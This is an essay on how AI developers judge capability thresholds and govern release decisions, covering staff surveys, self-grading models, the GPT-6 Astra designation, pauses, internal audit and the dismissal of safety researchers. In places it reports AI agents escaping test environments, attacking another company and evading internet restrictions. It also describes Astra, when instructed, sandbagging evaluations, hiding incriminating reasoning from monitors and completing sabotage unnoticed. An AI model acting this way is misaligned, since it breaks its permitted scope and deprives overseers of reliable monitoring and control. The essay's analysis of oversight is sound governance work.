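Once Opus 4.6 had passed most of the automated tests, Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of its own technical staff to judge whether the model had reached the AI research threshold. At the time, a model reached that threshold if it could do the whole job of a junior Anthropic researcher working remotely. The survey asked sixteen people whether there was a more than 50% chance that better scaffolding and tools could make the model a drop-in replacement for such a researcher within three months.

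Eleven of the sixteen said this was unlikely, three thought it likely with those improvements, and two said the model could already do the job. Anthropic had set no pass mark, though it broadly expected that a model over the threshold would get many yes answers. It contacted the five who had answered yes, some of whose other comments seemed inconsistent with that answer. According to Anthropic, they had either been thinking of a different or easier threshold or became more pessimistic on reflection. The company then reported that none of the sixteen believed the model could become such a replacement within three months.

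Anthropic had good reason to clear up misunderstandings, but it looked for them only among the people whose answers suggested danger. If two of the other eleven had given reassuring answers because they misread the question, nobody would have found out. Following up with everyone, or with a random few from each side, would have avoided this bias.

METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), which examined Anthropic's February risk report, also found that one of the five had never directly said that the model fell short. METR thought it more accurate to say that one person had not answered directly and that the other fifteen, after the follow-up, put the chance below 50%. "Below 50%" was the lowest answer available, so someone who thought the chance was 1% and someone who thought it was 49% would have ticked the same box. The survey's introduction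 described it as one of the main inputs to the decision, and the heading above the crucial question referred to capabilities "we don't expect to see".

METR saw only summaries of the follow-up conversations and had no reason to think that Anthropic had put strong pressure on anyone. It also agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low, but largely because of its own tests and because months of public use had produced no credible reports of such automation. METR said it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion if it had relied only on the evidence in the original risk report.

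The choice of respondents also affects a survey like this. Anthropic's earlier surveys had concentrated on heavy users of its models, but this one deliberately included staff in general research and maintenance. The company worried that heavy users might have work that was unusually easy to automate, though it recognised that people with little experience of a model may judge it badly. The broader sample gave lower estimates of productivity, but they still ranged from a gain of 30% to one of 700%, with a median of 100%, so staff were either having very different experiences or measuring different things. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR treated claims of roughly twelvefold productivity in later staff polls as very weak evidence, because staff had answered with little effort and one person's gain does not speed up the whole company by the same amount.

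### Models that help to grade themselves

Under time pressure, Anthropic's staff used Opus 4.6 extensively to debug the software used to test it and to analyse the results. Anthropic itself raised this as a problem and warned that teams might accept code changes they didn't fully understand. It thought the risk was small for Opus 4.6, partly because it had found no evidence that the model had dangerous goals. Because the search for dangerous goals is itself an evaluation, such findings will be less reassuring as evaluations depend more on the models.

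The practice also has benefits. Anthropic tried using Claude to compare results across its AI research tests, which revealed grading failures and cases in which the model had used forbidden solutions. Human reviewers had caught such solutions in an earlier model only by reading transcripts.

In September 2026 Anthropic used its own models to rate how much of its research they were doing, and disclosed that it had done so. It reported that Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. It is hard to say which way the company's interests would bias such a figure, because a high one is good advertising for the product but also suggests that a safety threshold is near. Having people rate a sample of the same work without seeing the models' ratings would show whether those ratings were too high or too low.

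### The verdicts on Claude Opus 5.5

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, which the company released on 22 September, treats the model as having reached CB-1, Anthropic's threshold for help with known chemical and biological weapons, but not CB-2, which concerns novel ones. Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from the earlier Claude Mythos 5.1 and had not improved on several weaknesses that Anthropic had considered disqualifying for CB-2.

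Comparing each model with the last can miss gradual change, as Anthropic warned in February. The company's list of disqualifying weaknesses helps to catch such change if the list stays the same from one model to the next.

On AI research, Anthropic judged that Opus 5.5 was still far from replacing its scientists and engineers, and that its internal measures did not show that AI had caused a sustained doubling in the pace of development. It said external testing was consistent with this. METR (2026) tested the model on five tasks over ten business days but stated that this work was not meant to verify whether the model complied with any specific threshold in Anthropic's policies. The testing therefore supported Anthropic's view of the model but did not confirm its judgment about the threshold.

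Estimates of the speed of progress then rose as they included newer models. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's estimate in the Opus 5.5 system card was a speed-up of at least 1.5 times. The Haiku 5.5 system card gave 1.7. METR's estimate in November was 1.9, and Infobae explains that it was higher than the Haiku figure because METR had included new models that Anthropic had not yet released. System cards concentrate on released models, but the threshold concerns how fast the company is advancing, and its best unreleased models are essential evidence of that.

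Testers must also choose whether to count all of the acceleration or only the part caused by AI. METR estimated, with much uncertainty, that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. Suppose that progress were 2.1 times as fast as before. If AI accounted for 80% of the extra 1.1, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.9 times. A tester would then find that progress had doubled with AI as a major cause, but not that AI alone had doubled it. METR also warned that its index covers tasks that are easy to check, which may exaggerate the improvement, and that the earlier period used for comparison may have been unusually slow.

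Anthropic kept the judgement about its threshold for itself. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), co-founder Sam McCandlish said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He promised that Anthropic would separately analyse where it stood against its policy.

### When a company "cannot rule out" a danger

Some evaluations have two cutoff scores. The tester can rule a danger out if the model scores below the lower one, and accepts that the model has the ability if it scores above the higher one. In one of Anthropic's virology tests the cutoffs were 50% and 80%, and a score in between called for more testing. If doubt remains, the company may decide to act as though the model had crossed the capability threshold. This precaution reverses the burden of proof, because the company accepts the obligations that come with the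 threshold without evidence that it needs to.

In May 2025, Anthropic applied its ASL-3 protections to Claude Opus 4 without having established that the model required them. Anthropic also said its case that Opus 4.6 had not reached the AI research threshold was "more tenuous than for any previous model", so it prepared the sabotage risk report that reaching the threshold would have required.

These decisions suggest that commercial pressure does not turn every doubtful result into a negative one. A company that only wanted a quick release would have had little reason to call its own evidence tenuous, take on extra work because of it, or choose model snapshots cautiously.

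A company's response to an uncertain result is better evidence of its caution when the precaution would be burdensome. For Opus 4.6 the burden was fairly small, since the research threshold required ASL-3 security, which the model already had, and a written case that the risks were acceptable. Anthropic also admitted to substantial uncertainty about the model's help with the most serious biological weapons, where a positive finding would have called for a higher level of protection, but it judged that the model had not crossed that threshold. The evidence also differed, because people using the model were still producing protocols that would not work, so the greater burden may not have been the reason for that judgment.

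### Testing a competitor's models

In the summer of 2025, rivals Anthropic and OpenAI each ran their in-house safety tests on models the other had already released, and both published their findings on 27 August. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, while OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Both companies relaxed some of the external safeguards on their own models to keep those safeguards from interfering with the tests.

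Both companies found strengths and weaknesses in the other's models. Anthropic judged o3 at least as well behaved as its own models overall, but found GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 much too willing to help with harmful requests. OpenAI found that the Claude models were good at putting a developer's instructions ahead of a user's conflicting ones, but less good than o3 and o4-mini at resisting jailbreaks. In a test of factual accuracy, the Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of the questions. OpenAI's models answered more of them but made more mistakes, so the ranking depended on how much a refusal should count against a model.

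The exercise showed that competitors can test each other's models and publish unflattering results about their own. But it was much easier than a threshold evaluation, because the tests mainly covered how models behaved, not whether they had reached a dangerous level of ability, and no release depended on the outcome. To judge a threshold before a launch, a tester would need the unreleased model and probably details of how to draw out its full abilities, which a developer has good commercial reasons to keep from a rival. The rival also has mixed motives, because it might gain from a damaging result but might be lenient with a company that will soon test its models in return.

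Timing also limited the exchange, regardless of how much the companies trusted each other. The exercise did not cover GPT-5, OpenAI's newest model, which the company had released on 7 August, before the results appeared.

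## Who decides the response to a result

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide how to respond to a finding about risk. The company's experts draft a risk report, colleagues criticise it, and the two executives receive both the report and the criticism. They make the "ultimate determination" on whether the assessment is adequate and on any development or deployment plans that depend on it. They then send their decision, the report and the criticism to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which ordinarily have no vote. Any outside reviewer also receives the report after the decision, within a week of the board receiving it.

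Anthropic releases models more often than it publishes risk reports. The Responsible Scaling Officer must approve any release between reports, and Anthropic must publish a separate analysis if the new model is significantly more capable than those it has already analysed. For a model that only its own staff use, Anthropic has 30 days to publish such an analysis after deciding that the model could pose significantly greater risks. The next full report must then consider whether it was reasonable to start using the model, though staff may have relied on it for months by then.

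OpenAI separates advice on how to respond to a result from the decision itself. Under the 2025 framework, staff send test results to the Safety Advisory Group, which OpenAI describes as a cross-functional group of its leaders. The group judges whether the model has crossed a threshold, or asks for deeper testing. If the model has crossed one, the group reads a separate report on safeguards and recommends deployment, more tests or stronger protections. OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision.

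The framework also calls for the group's recommendations to be "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk. This is a sensible way to avoid needless delay, but it means the advisers weigh the disruption before leadership does. If leadership accepted every recommendation for a year, an outsider couldn't tell whether leadership was deferring to the group or the group was recommending only what leadership would accept.

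The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework gave the decision to committees. When a model reached an alert threshold, bodies "such as" the company's AGI Safety Council, its Responsibility and Safety Council or Google's Trust & Compliance Council had to approve a response plan. The company could release the model generally only after the appropriate body found the safety case (a structured argument that the model is safe enough) adequate, but the framework didn't specify which body that was. Google DeepMind has since revised the framework, so its row in the table is older than the others.

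| Company and text | Who recommends | Who decides | Who must be told | Who can overrule | Room to proceed above a threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Internal experts and reviewers | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Board and trust, after the decision | Board and trust, whose approval is necessary if the case rests largely on rivals' risks | The two executives find that benefits justify the risks |
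| OpenAI, April 2025 | Safety Advisory Group | OpenAI leadership | Board's Safety and Security Committee, as overseer | Leadership can reject the group's advice; the board committee oversees leadership | Safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, or a rival has raised the baseline |
| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Staff who prepare the response plan and safety case | One or more internal councils | Governments, as an aim, if a serious risk to the public remains unmitigated | No body named for this purpose | A council finds the safety case adequate |

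In all three companies, the final decision belongs to people whose employer wants to sell the model. Anthropic's arrangement at least makes clear who is responsible. Outsiders could learn more from OpenAI's, because leadership's rejection of a recommendation from the Safety Advisory Group would be a warning sign. OpenAI records the group's decisions and reasoning, and employees can ask for a summary. It promises to explain publicly why it deployed a model, but not to publish what the group recommended.

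### Responses that leave little to choose

Some results trigger a response without a manager having to choose it. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI set up automatic monitoring of its training runs and tests. If the monitors detect a likely violation of a critical security boundary, they page the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects those teams to pause the activity unless they can establish conclusively within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. The default is therefore to pause, whereas in an ordinary release decision someone has to argue for stopping.

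Anthropic took a similar approach once it became hard to judge whether a model had crossed its threshold for automated AI research. When it launched Claude Opus 4.5, it committed to writing a sabotage risk report for every later frontier model that clearly exceeded Opus 4.5's capabilities. Showing that a new model is more capable than an old one is much easier than showing that it could replace a researcher. Anthropic therefore wrote a report for Opus 4.6 even though it judged that the model hadn't crossed the threshold.

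OpenAI's framework has the most drastic automatic response. OpenAI must "halt further development" of a model at the Critical level until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. Leadership doesn't have to weigh anything at that point, but the halt begins only once OpenAI finds, by "holistic judgment" of all the evidence, that the model is Critical.

A false alarm in one training run delays work by a few hours, so a company can reasonably let a monitor stop the run. Mistakenly halting a whole model could lose the company months of work and a large share of the year's revenue. This is a fair reason to want human judgement in the larger decision, but it also gives decision-makers the most discretion when they are under the most commercial pressure.

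### Permission to go ahead

All three frameworks can allow a developer to release a model that has crossed a threshold. Under Anthropic's 2025 policy, such a model needed a specified set of stronger safeguards. If Anthropic couldn't apply them at once, it had to reduce the risk to an acceptable level in the meantime. Under the current policy, the company explains whether the benefits justify the risks. Two executives with the same test results could disagree about that in good faith, because the answer depends on how much good they expect the model to do.

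The board and the trust get a vote only if the argument about rivals' models plays "a major role" in the decision. The Responsible Scaling Officer judges whether it does, and is also one of the two people whose decision stands if there is no vote. In a doubtful case, the officer could decide that no vote is necessary.

To use its rival-release clause, OpenAI must rigorously confirm what the rival has done, acknowledge the change publicly and remain more protective than the rival. These conditions would make an abuse of the clause fairly visible. However, the Safety Advisory Group also considers the "baseline risk from other deployments" when it makes its ordinary judgement that safeguards are sufficient, and the framework doesn't require OpenAI to acknowledge this publicly. A rival's carelessness could therefore influence a release without OpenAI invoking the clause.

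### The designation and release of GPT-6 Astra

On 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra, an unreleased model. It had reached this conclusion the night before, based on several days of internal tests and expert opinions, according to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). It added monitoring for when Astra used tools and paused work that didn't meet its new security requirements. Some training and testing of Astra met these requirements and continued.

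The formal finding came 25 days later. Astra had scored 100% on a test of building attacks from known software flaws, but OpenAI worried that the model might have seen the answers in training. It made a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws in V8, the engine that runs web code in the Chrome browser. Astra did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and found two previously unknown flaws during the test. In trials led by experts, Astra broke out of a hardened browser and ran commands on the underlying computer. It also gained full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user's account.

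A model meets the Critical threshold if it can exploit unknown flaws in "many" hardened critical systems, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets when given only a high-level goal. The second criterion doesn't specify a number of systems. OpenAI described Astra in terms close to the first criterion, though its published examples concerned only a few systems. It could have argued that a few systems were not "many" and that its tests hadn't settled whether Astra met the second criterion. Instead, it declared the threshold met, which is some evidence that it was willing to interpret its own criteria cautiously.

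In the same announcement, on 1 September, OpenAI declared that Astra's safeguards were sufficient for release. If it had declared Astra Critical on 7 August, the rule about halting development would have required it to stop all further development until it had specified a Critical standard. It had only failed to rule that level out, so it could choose which work to stop. It restarted its largest training run for future versions of Astra on 28 August, four days before it found that Astra was Critical. That finding would have triggered the halt, but by the time OpenAI made it, it had already decided that the protections were good enough.

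This may not have been an attempt to avoid the halt. Gathering better evidence takes time, the framework separately requires extra safeguards for models that OpenAI only expects to become Critical, and OpenAI did delay parts of the work. Still, an automatic rule gives weak protection if the company subject to it controls when it is triggered. A stricter version would apply the halt as soon as the company could not rule out the danger, and lift it when the evidence improved.

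OpenAI had also written in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical level. The rewrite it announced in August was still unfinished when it made the designation. Readers therefore had no earlier published Critical standard to compare with Astra's safeguards, only the company's description of what it had done and its conclusion that this was enough.

The evidence was mixed. On a set of cyber jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The requests Astra did not refuse would still have had to pass other filters and account checks. OpenAI also gave the models tempting opportunities to attack surrounding systems instead of solving an assigned problem. GPT-5.6 Sol, tested without its production safeguards, did so in 56% of the tests, while Astra never did.

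OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) disclosed that Astra was also harder to monitor than its predecessor. The monitors rely partly on the reasoning a model writes out before it acts. Astra was better at controlling that reasoning and less likely to include incriminating material in it. When OpenAI told it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly on evaluations without detection and sometimes complete sabotage tasks unnoticed. OpenAI had no comparable evidence of Astra doing this unprompted, and found it less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to break restrictions overall.

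Whoever approved the release thus accepted a weaker second line of defence because the first appeared to have improved. That may have been the right choice, but the phrase "sufficiently minimize" gives no method for making it. Six days after the launch, OpenAI added a caution to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings. In its 1 September announcement, OpenAI wrote throughout of what "we believe" but did not disclose what the Safety Advisory Group had recommended or which executive had made the decision.

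The rollout began on 3 September. Organisations in OpenAI's Daybreak Access programme came first, and paying ChatGPT customers and outside software developers were to follow "in the coming days", as Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported. A small group of testers kept exclusive access to the most advanced cyber capabilities. OpenAI meant to give most of its paying customers some version of Astra within days, so the restriction was mainly on what users could do with it. This works only as long as the safeguards prevent ordinary customers from using the restricted capabilities.

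OpenAI had an obvious commercial reason to move quickly. Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) described the company as "striving to regain the initiative" and claiming to have surpassed Anthropic's best models. Only two days separated the designation and the release, so the public had almost no time to question either.

### GPT-5.3-Codex and the meaning of a table

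In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model and the first it treated as High in cybersecurity, the level below Critical. A watchdog group, the Midas Project, said that OpenAI had not applied its own framework, which called for safeguards against the model itself acting harmfully. OpenAI replied that it interpreted the wording as requiring those safeguards only if the model was also capable of long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without a person directing it.

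The disagreement comes from a table in OpenAI's framework. One column describes the dangers of a model with High cyber capability, and the next lists the safeguards. The safeguards include protections against misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developer didn't intend) "for large-scale internal deployment", with no condition about autonomy. The words "in conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability" appear only in the dangers column, where OpenAI explains that an autonomous model might disable the company's own controls.

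The watchdog's reading follows the list as written. If OpenAI had wanted to limit that safeguard to autonomous models, it could have put the limit beside it, as it did with "large-scale". OpenAI's reading fits the safeguards' purpose, which is to address the dangers in the neighbouring column. The only danger there that involves a misbehaving model also involves autonomy. I find the watchdog's reading more natural, but OpenAI's isn't absurd.

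OpenAI's reading also makes the safeguard depend on whether the model had long-range autonomy. This was much less certain than whether to treat the model as High, which the company had already decided to do. OpenAI had put long-range autonomy among its research categories, which cover abilities that it could not yet measure rigorously or that were not dangerous in themselves. Applying the safeguard would therefore require another internal judgement, for which the framework sets no numerical test.

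A company that interprets its own rules has an advantage even if it acts in good faith. It wrote the rules before it knew which model they would affect, but it interprets them when the model is finished and the launch date is near. It can also say what it intended the rules to mean, and nobody outside the company can check. If it gains from ambiguity, it has little reason to write clearer rules next time.

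When a contract term is truly ambiguous, courts may read it against the party that drafted it, which gives drafters a reason to be precise. Anthropic read its own policy in a similar way in 2024. It had replaced some placeholder tests without amending the policy, which was ambiguous but could be read as requiring an amendment. Anthropic thought the new tests were better, but it listed the episode among cases where it had fallen short of the full letter of the policy, and it rewrote the unclear passage. The admission was voluntary and concerned a small matter. A developer would find it much harder to adopt the unfavourable reading if that would delay a product.

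If it's unclear whether OpenAI's framework covers a model, the company's Safety Advisory Group makes the final determination. This produces an answer quickly, but the group is part of the company that wrote the framework. Now that California's Senate Bill 53 binds large developers to their published frameworks, a court could make the final decision on how to interpret the text, including its tables.

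### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI stopped or delayed valuable work several times in 2026. Right after the Hugging Face breach, it paused the use of frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could run code or reach the internet, then reviewed each item of work before letting it resume. It also suspended some training for two weeks. OpenAI said these measures caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". They are evidence against the view that developers will never give up a commercial advantage for safety.

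The breach explains much of the decision to pause. OpenAI's agents had attacked another company, and Axios noted that OpenAI and its competitors were facing greater scrutiny after models had escaped their test environments. In those conditions, a pause also protects a company's reputation and its relations with lawmakers. Carrying on as before might have been more damaging than losing two weeks of training.

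OpenAI paused work a second time in September, stopping other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. It said it would resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards. The Press Trust of India reported that an agent in a training run had got around internet restrictions on 20 September and queried an outside chatbot. The Associated Press linked the pause to agents that had probed US government websites during the summer. In both accounts, OpenAI acted after a failure had happened.

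The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra is better evidence, because it followed from test results. The Wall Street Journal reported on 28 September that OpenAI had dropped the public release planned for October after internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope. OpenAI had justified releasing the original Astra partly because it was far more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to stay within that scope. Releasing a successor that failed on the same point would have undermined the argument for both models. OpenAI seems to have applied its standard consistently, even though this meant dropping a release it had already scheduled.

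Even so, the result was apparently bad enough to make the decision fairly clear, and it came days after the company had paused its most advanced work. We can't infer from this case what leadership would do in an uneventful month if a model stayed within its scope 99% of the time and a competitor was about to launch.

Anthropic's pause on general releases, announced on 30 November, was more clearly voluntary. Its policy requires delay only in a few competitive situations, and Anthropic clarified in April that it remained free to pause in others. That freedom is useful because no policy can anticipate every danger. But the policy does not oblige Anthropic to use it, and the company decides when to resume, just as OpenAI judged for itself when it had met its conditions for ending the August pause.

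These episodes show that companies can stop when something has clearly gone wrong. They show much less about how companies handle borderline results, which rarely attract attention. A company could pause after every serious incident and still choose to release after every doubtful test result, and outsiders could not tell from its record of pauses. They would need to see every decision, including those to release, with the advisers' recommendation for each. OpenAI already documents the Safety Advisory Group's recommendations and reasoning internally. If it published them after a delay, with sensitive details removed, readers could count how often the group had asked for more time and how often leadership had refused.

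## Checks inside the company

Outsiders see few of these decisions, but a company can let its own reviewers and directors see all of them. Banks and other large companies usually organise such people according to the Three Lines Model, which the Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA) publishes and last updated in September 2024. In a bank, the first line is the lending staff, who make the loans and manage their risks. The second is the risk department, which advises the lenders, sets limits and challenges loans that look unsafe. The third is internal audit, which checks loan files to see whether the lenders kept to the limits and whether the limits made sense, and reports to the board.

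A few practical arrangements keep internal auditors independent. The board hires and fires the chief auditor, approves the audit plan and its budget, and can meet the auditor without managers present. Auditors may see any record and question anyone. They make no management decisions and do not give assurance on work they were recently responsible for. A risk department can also report directly to the board, but because it takes part in management's decisions, the Institute of Internal Auditors considers it "never fully independent from management".

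The model became popular after the financial crisis of 2007–2008, and most listed companies have adopted it, but there is little evidence that it works. Jonas Schuett (2022), in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI*, recommended it to AI companies but found no high-quality study of whether it reduces risk. Internal audit alone has somewhat better support. In a survey covering 37 multinational companies in Germany, managers of audited units perceived a greater fall in risk than managers of units without an audit, though a manager's impression is weak evidence. Critics of the model complain that putting several people in charge leaves nobody really in charge, and that a risk department may not realise it sees only what the first line chooses to show it.

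### Where the developers' teams fit

Schuett, a researcher at GovAI, puts research leads and product managers in the first line of defense, and risk and legal staff in the second. He is wary of counting safety, ethics and policy teams as a risk department because they rarely see themselves as responsible for managing the company's risks. But under the current frameworks, safety staff do much of the risk management.

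At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group belongs in the second line because it challenges the people who want to release a model but only advises the leadership. Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had put all its safety governance under this group, whose leaders rotate through one-year terms. Rotation brings in new views, but a chair who expects to return to an ordinary job the next year may be reluctant to antagonize its managers.

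The specialists who assess catastrophic risks also belong in the second line. They are poorly placed to audit management, which can dissolve their team. TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) was based on a Financial Times report that OpenAI disputes. The company said that it had not disbanded its Preparedness team, and that its research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to the head of safety. On either account, OpenAI's management decides how to organise these specialists, and it has closed other safety teams before. TNW lists Superalignment in May 2024, AGI Readiness that October and Mission Alignment in February 2026.

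Anthropic's testing teams, and the colleagues who criticise their reports, also do second-line work. The Responsible Scaling Officer is harder to classify, because the officer both oversees the framework and decides, with the chief executive, whether to go ahead. The Institute of Internal Auditors allows one person to combine such roles, but that person can't then give the board an independent view of the decisions.

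Internal audit is the line that AI developers usually lack. Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, concluded from public information that no frontier developer seemed to have one. Large technology companies such as Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind, do have internal auditors, but Schuett had found a year earlier that they often neglected AI's risks to society. These findings are a few years old. Anthropic's stock market listing may well bring in more auditors, but the work of those hired to check the accounts won't necessarily cover virology trials.

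### An auditor who reports to the board

Schuett's main argument is that directors may be poorly informed, because most of them work part-time and depend for information on executives, who may tell them what they want to hear. If the head of risk tells the board that a model is safe enough, an internal auditor can tell the board how far to trust the method behind that claim.

Schuett would have the auditor examine how the company chooses which dangers to test for, sit in when staff discuss the results, and challenge interpretations that look biased. The auditor could also use early test results to predict later ones, which would give the board some idea of how well the tests generalise. The auditor would attend meetings, interview staff and read the files to find out whether the company was following its framework or merely ticking boxes.

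Schuett illustrates the problem with OpenAI's board, which dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023 and reportedly felt that he had withheld important information. Many of the details were not public, and Schuett doesn't claim that an internal auditor would have changed the outcome.

He also concedes that auditors cause delay. OpenAI spent six months on safety work before releasing GPT-4, and he thinks an auditor would plausibly have found flaws in some of its methods, which might have delayed the release by weeks or months. Managers can win over an auditor informally even if the auditor formally reports directly to the board. Few people know both auditing and frontier AI, and there is no established method for auditing a developer's safety work.

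Schuett wants companies to have both internal and outside auditors. Outside auditors are further from management, but they often lack context and see the company only at intervals, and the company may refuse to show them its most sensitive research. I find his case convincing as far as it goes, mainly because the usual objection to outside checking, that the material is too secret to share, doesn't apply to internal auditors.

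### Risk responsibilities in the EU Code

The European Union's Code of Practice is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* requires signatories to divide responsibility for severe risks into oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. These four roles correspond closely to the IIA's Three Lines Model, which includes the board but does not count it as a line.

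| Responsibility in the Code | Nearest part of the Three Lines Model | Who might hold it at a developer |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Board | A board committee on safety |
| Ownership | First line | Heads of research and product |
| Support and monitoring | Second line | Head of safety or a chief risk officer |
| Assurance | Third line | Head of internal audit |

The Code's requirements for assurance are looser than the model's. A company may assign assurance to a chief auditor or to "a relevant sub-committee", with support from an internal audit function "or equivalent" and from outsiders "as appropriate". The clause doesn't require the board to hire and fire the person in charge of assurance. A developer could argue that an existing safety committee is equivalent to internal audit, even if the committee has no staff to examine records.

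The Code also says that everyone with one of these responsibilities should have enough people, money, information and computing power. Without computing power, an auditor can't rerun an evaluation and has to rely on the score the testers report. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) gives 2 August 2026 as the start of the Commission's enforcement of the underlying rules, so the Commission can now ask a company that signed the Code how it filled these posts.

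### OpenAI's committee and Anthropic's trust

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee consists of directors of the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls the business. When OpenAI made it an independent oversight committee in September 2024, the company said its leaders would brief the committee on safety evaluations for major releases. The committee and the full board could delay a launch until the company had dealt with their concerns. During OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025, the attorney general of Delaware described a stronger power for the committee to require new safeguards or halt a release, even if the company's thresholds allowed the release.

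The committee's power to stop a release avoids much of the trouble with interpreting thresholds. For example, the committee could have stopped GPT-5.3-Codex without first deciding what the disputed table in the framework meant. But the committee relies on briefings from the people whose releases it might stop, which is the problem Schuett wants internal audit to solve. Public accounts of OpenAI's pauses in 2026 attribute them to the company, without specifying whether the committee ordered them, approved them or was only told about them.

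The main power of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is to elect and remove some of the company's directors. When Anthropic introduced the trust in 2023, it said that the trustees would have no financial stake in the company, would choose their own successors and would eventually elect a majority of the board. The trust chose Jay Kreps as a director in 2024 and Reed Hastings in 2025. Under the 2023 arrangements, a large enough majority of shareholders could change the trust's rules without the trustees' consent.

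The trustees see each risk report only after the executives have decided on it, and their few approval rights don't cover new thresholds or ordinary releases. Replacing directors might change how Anthropic behaves over several years, but it is poorly suited to stopping a launch planned for next week. OpenAI's committee has more formal power to stop a model, but Anthropic's trustees are more independent of the company's financial interests.

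### Staff who speak up

Employees often know about a problem before any director does. Suppose an engineer thinks a model is showing signs of seeking power, but the research lead wants to release it anyway. Schuett suggests the engineer could go to internal audit, which does not answer to the research lead and can take the matter to the board. Since the auditor works for the company, the engineer wouldn't have to reveal dangerous details to an outsider.

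California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to give safety staff an anonymous internal channel for reporting serious dangers, and protects those who go to the authorities. The EU Code lists possible signs of a healthy risk culture. One is that staff say in anonymous surveys that they are comfortable raising concerns. Another is that the company doesn't dismiss, demote or sue people for giving "competent authorities" information they reasonably believe to be true about severe risks. The list doesn't mention outside evaluators, though safety staff may talk to them far more often than to a regulator. The experts who led the Code's drafting thought existing legal protection was too limited and wanted the EU's AI Office to open its own channel for whistleblowers.

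Many employees have spoken publicly instead. Jasmine Wang, then a researcher at OpenAI, wrote that she and 1,385 others had signed a petition asking the US government to pace AI development. She guessed that the signatories made up 8–10% of all staff at frontier developers (Mowshowitz, *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*).

Safety staff who hold shares in their employer have a personal reason to stay quiet. If a researcher owns $3 million of stock and expects a delay to reduce the company's value by 4%, she expects the delay to cost her $120,000. Shares can also encourage staff to speak up, because a catastrophe would ruin the shares' value, and someone who has already sold a few million dollars' worth can afford to resign. The pressure to stay quiet is probably strongest on people who would lose unvested shares if they left.

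Companies can also use equity to silence people directly. Vox reported in May 2024 that departing OpenAI employees risked losing equity they had already earned if they didn't sign agreements not to criticise the company. OpenAI dropped the condition and said it had never taken back anyone's vested equity. Paying safety staff and auditors entirely in cash would reduce the conflict of interest, but the developer might lose good candidates to rivals that offer shares.

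### The dismissals of October 2026

On 1 October 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it had dismissed three researchers, whom The Wall Street Journal named as Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak Of Confidential Data* relayed that Korbak was on the safety team and the others worked on alignment. OpenAI said they had mishandled sensitive information "outside established company procedures", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info*. The Wall Street Journal's sources said the three had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside safety organisation.

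Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR, whose investigators spent six days in OpenAI's offices studying the Hugging Face breach. In a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that OpenAI told him it was firing him for how he communicated with METR. He said it gave him no details and put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added. He believed OpenAI actually fired him because he had warned for months that it was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning.

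Balesni had also worked on the Hugging Face investigation. He wrote that OpenAI accused him of "speaking too much to third party safety organizations" and implied that he had leaked its intellectual property, which he denied. According to the Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the researchers' open letter said he had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) quotes him calling the dismissals "pretextual" and inviting OpenAI to send any specific concerns directly to the three researchers.

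Wang, by contrast, said OpenAI had dismissed her over access to an executive's email, which it had given her for recruiting work. By her account, she asked the IT department to end the access when she finished, later opened a confidential message by accident in a phone app, and told the executive soon afterwards. UA.News' *Fired OpenAI researchers deny data mishandling*, which summarises a TechCrunch report, adds that OpenAI did not directly answer questions about which policies the three had broken.

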